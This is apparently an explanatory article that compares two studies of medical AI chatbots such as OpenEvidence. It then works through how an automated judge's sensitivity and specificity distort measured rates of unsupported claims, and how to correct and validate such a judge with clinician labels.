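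UpToDate criticised the small, non-reproducible sample and the lack of a rigorous clinical reference standard. OpenEvidence's main methodological complaint was that the models might have trained on the public tests. That objection doesn't apply to the 100 private questions, but keeping them private prevents others from reproducing the result.

The reviewers also questioned why the researchers used browsers for the clinical tools and APIs for the other models. The researchers replied that the tools had no public API. When a reviewer suggested matching the length or format of answers, the researchers declined because verbosity and layout are part of what clinicians experience. That is reasonable for measuring satisfaction, but it confounds length with quality.

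Feng and colleagues attribute the different results to the questions, the number and location of the graders, the scoring and possibly the prompts. They can't test these explanations without the other study's questions. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who worked on neither study, told Spichak that rating whole answers favours general-purpose models because they are more fluent. But in Real-POCQi, physicians rated whole answers and OpenEvidence won, so fluency can't determine the result in every study design.

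### Neither study measures support

Neither study had graders check each claim against its source. In Real-POCQi, physicians judged which answer was easier to verify. They spent a median of about two minutes on each comparison, so they probably rated how easy verification looked and did not attempt it.

Vishwanath and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess citation quality. They sorted the physicians' optional notes on low-scoring answers into 153 problems, of which 55 were incomplete content and only 4 were hallucinations or unsupported claims. Physicians can tell from experience when something is missing, but they are unlikely to notice an unsupported interval that sounds right.

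A third study, *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026), checked 4,979 of the tool's citations and confirmed none as fabricated, but did not test whether the references supported its claims. OpenEvidence's claims may still be better supported than its competitors', but its win in Real-POCQi is not evidence of that.

### When most flags are wrong

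Even an accurate judge can produce misleading results when unsupported claims are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and a judge flags 90% of the unsupported claims (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of the supported ones (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Supported | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The judge flags 14% of claims as unsupported, nearly three times the true share, and only 45 of its 140 flags (32%) are correct. A developer who deleted every flagged claim would remove 95 supported claims along with 45 unsupported ones. The same judge is much more useful when unsupported claims are common.

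| Truly unsupported | Flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.8% | 8% |
| 5% | 14% | 32% |
| 30% | 34% | 79% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |

This judge would flag 10% of claims as unsupported even if all of a chatbot's claims were supported. As chatbots improve, the measured rate therefore becomes less accurate, and a growing share of the flags are false alarms.

A standard correction from epidemiology recovers the true rate:

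true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the corrected rate is (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.80 = 5%. The correction fixes the overall rate but doesn't show which 45 flags are right. It is also sensitive to small errors in the specificity. With the same 14% flagged, a specificity of 92% would give a true rate of 7.3%, and one of 88% would give 2.6%.

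False alarms distort scores for whole answers even more. If a judge has an independent 10% chance of wrongly flagging each supported claim, it will mark 47% of fully supported six-claim answers as not fully supported (1 − 0.9⁶), and 88% of those with 20 claims. A low share of fully supported answers can therefore be due mainly to the judge's errors.

### Validating a judge on monitoring and treatment claims

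To use the correction, an evaluator needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the same kind of claims and sources. The evaluator should first define support, including how to treat partial support and whether the judge may use medical knowledge. Two clinicians can then independently label a sample, seeing only each claim and its comparison text, not the judge's verdict, and a third can settle disagreements. A full table of the judge's verdicts against the clinicians' labels is more useful than a kappa alone, because it shows whether the judge is too strict or too lenient.

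A random sample is inefficient when errors are rare. Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within about six percentage points takes roughly 100 unsupported claims. If 5% of claims are unsupported, the clinicians would have to label about 2,000 claims to find that many.

They could instead label separate samples of flagged and passed claims and weight the results by the size of each group. In the example above, 32% of the flagged claims and 0.6% of the passed ones are unsupported, which gives 0.14 × 0.32 + 0.86 × 0.006 = 5%. But the passed sample has to be large. If the clinicians checked 100 passed claims and found none unsupported, about 3% of all passed claims could still be unsupported. The judge would then have missed 26 of the 860, and its sensitivity would be about 63% instead of 90%.

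The sample also needs many claims about doses, durations, testing intervals, thresholds and what to do about a result. Some should be paired with a passage that contains the detail and others with one that omits it. For example, the claim "repeat potassium in two weeks" is unsupported if the passage only recommends regular tests. Using both kinds of passage shows whether a judge accepts familiar intervals from its own knowledge or flags every number. The sample should include correct statements that a guideline gives no interval, because some of the automated checks discard these before they reach the judge.

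The evaluator should calculate sensitivity and specificity separately for monitoring, treatment and other claims. For example, if a judge caught 76 of 80 unsupported claims about diagnosis and treatment but only 12 of 20 about monitoring, its overall sensitivity would be 88%, even though it missed two in five of the unsupported monitoring claims.
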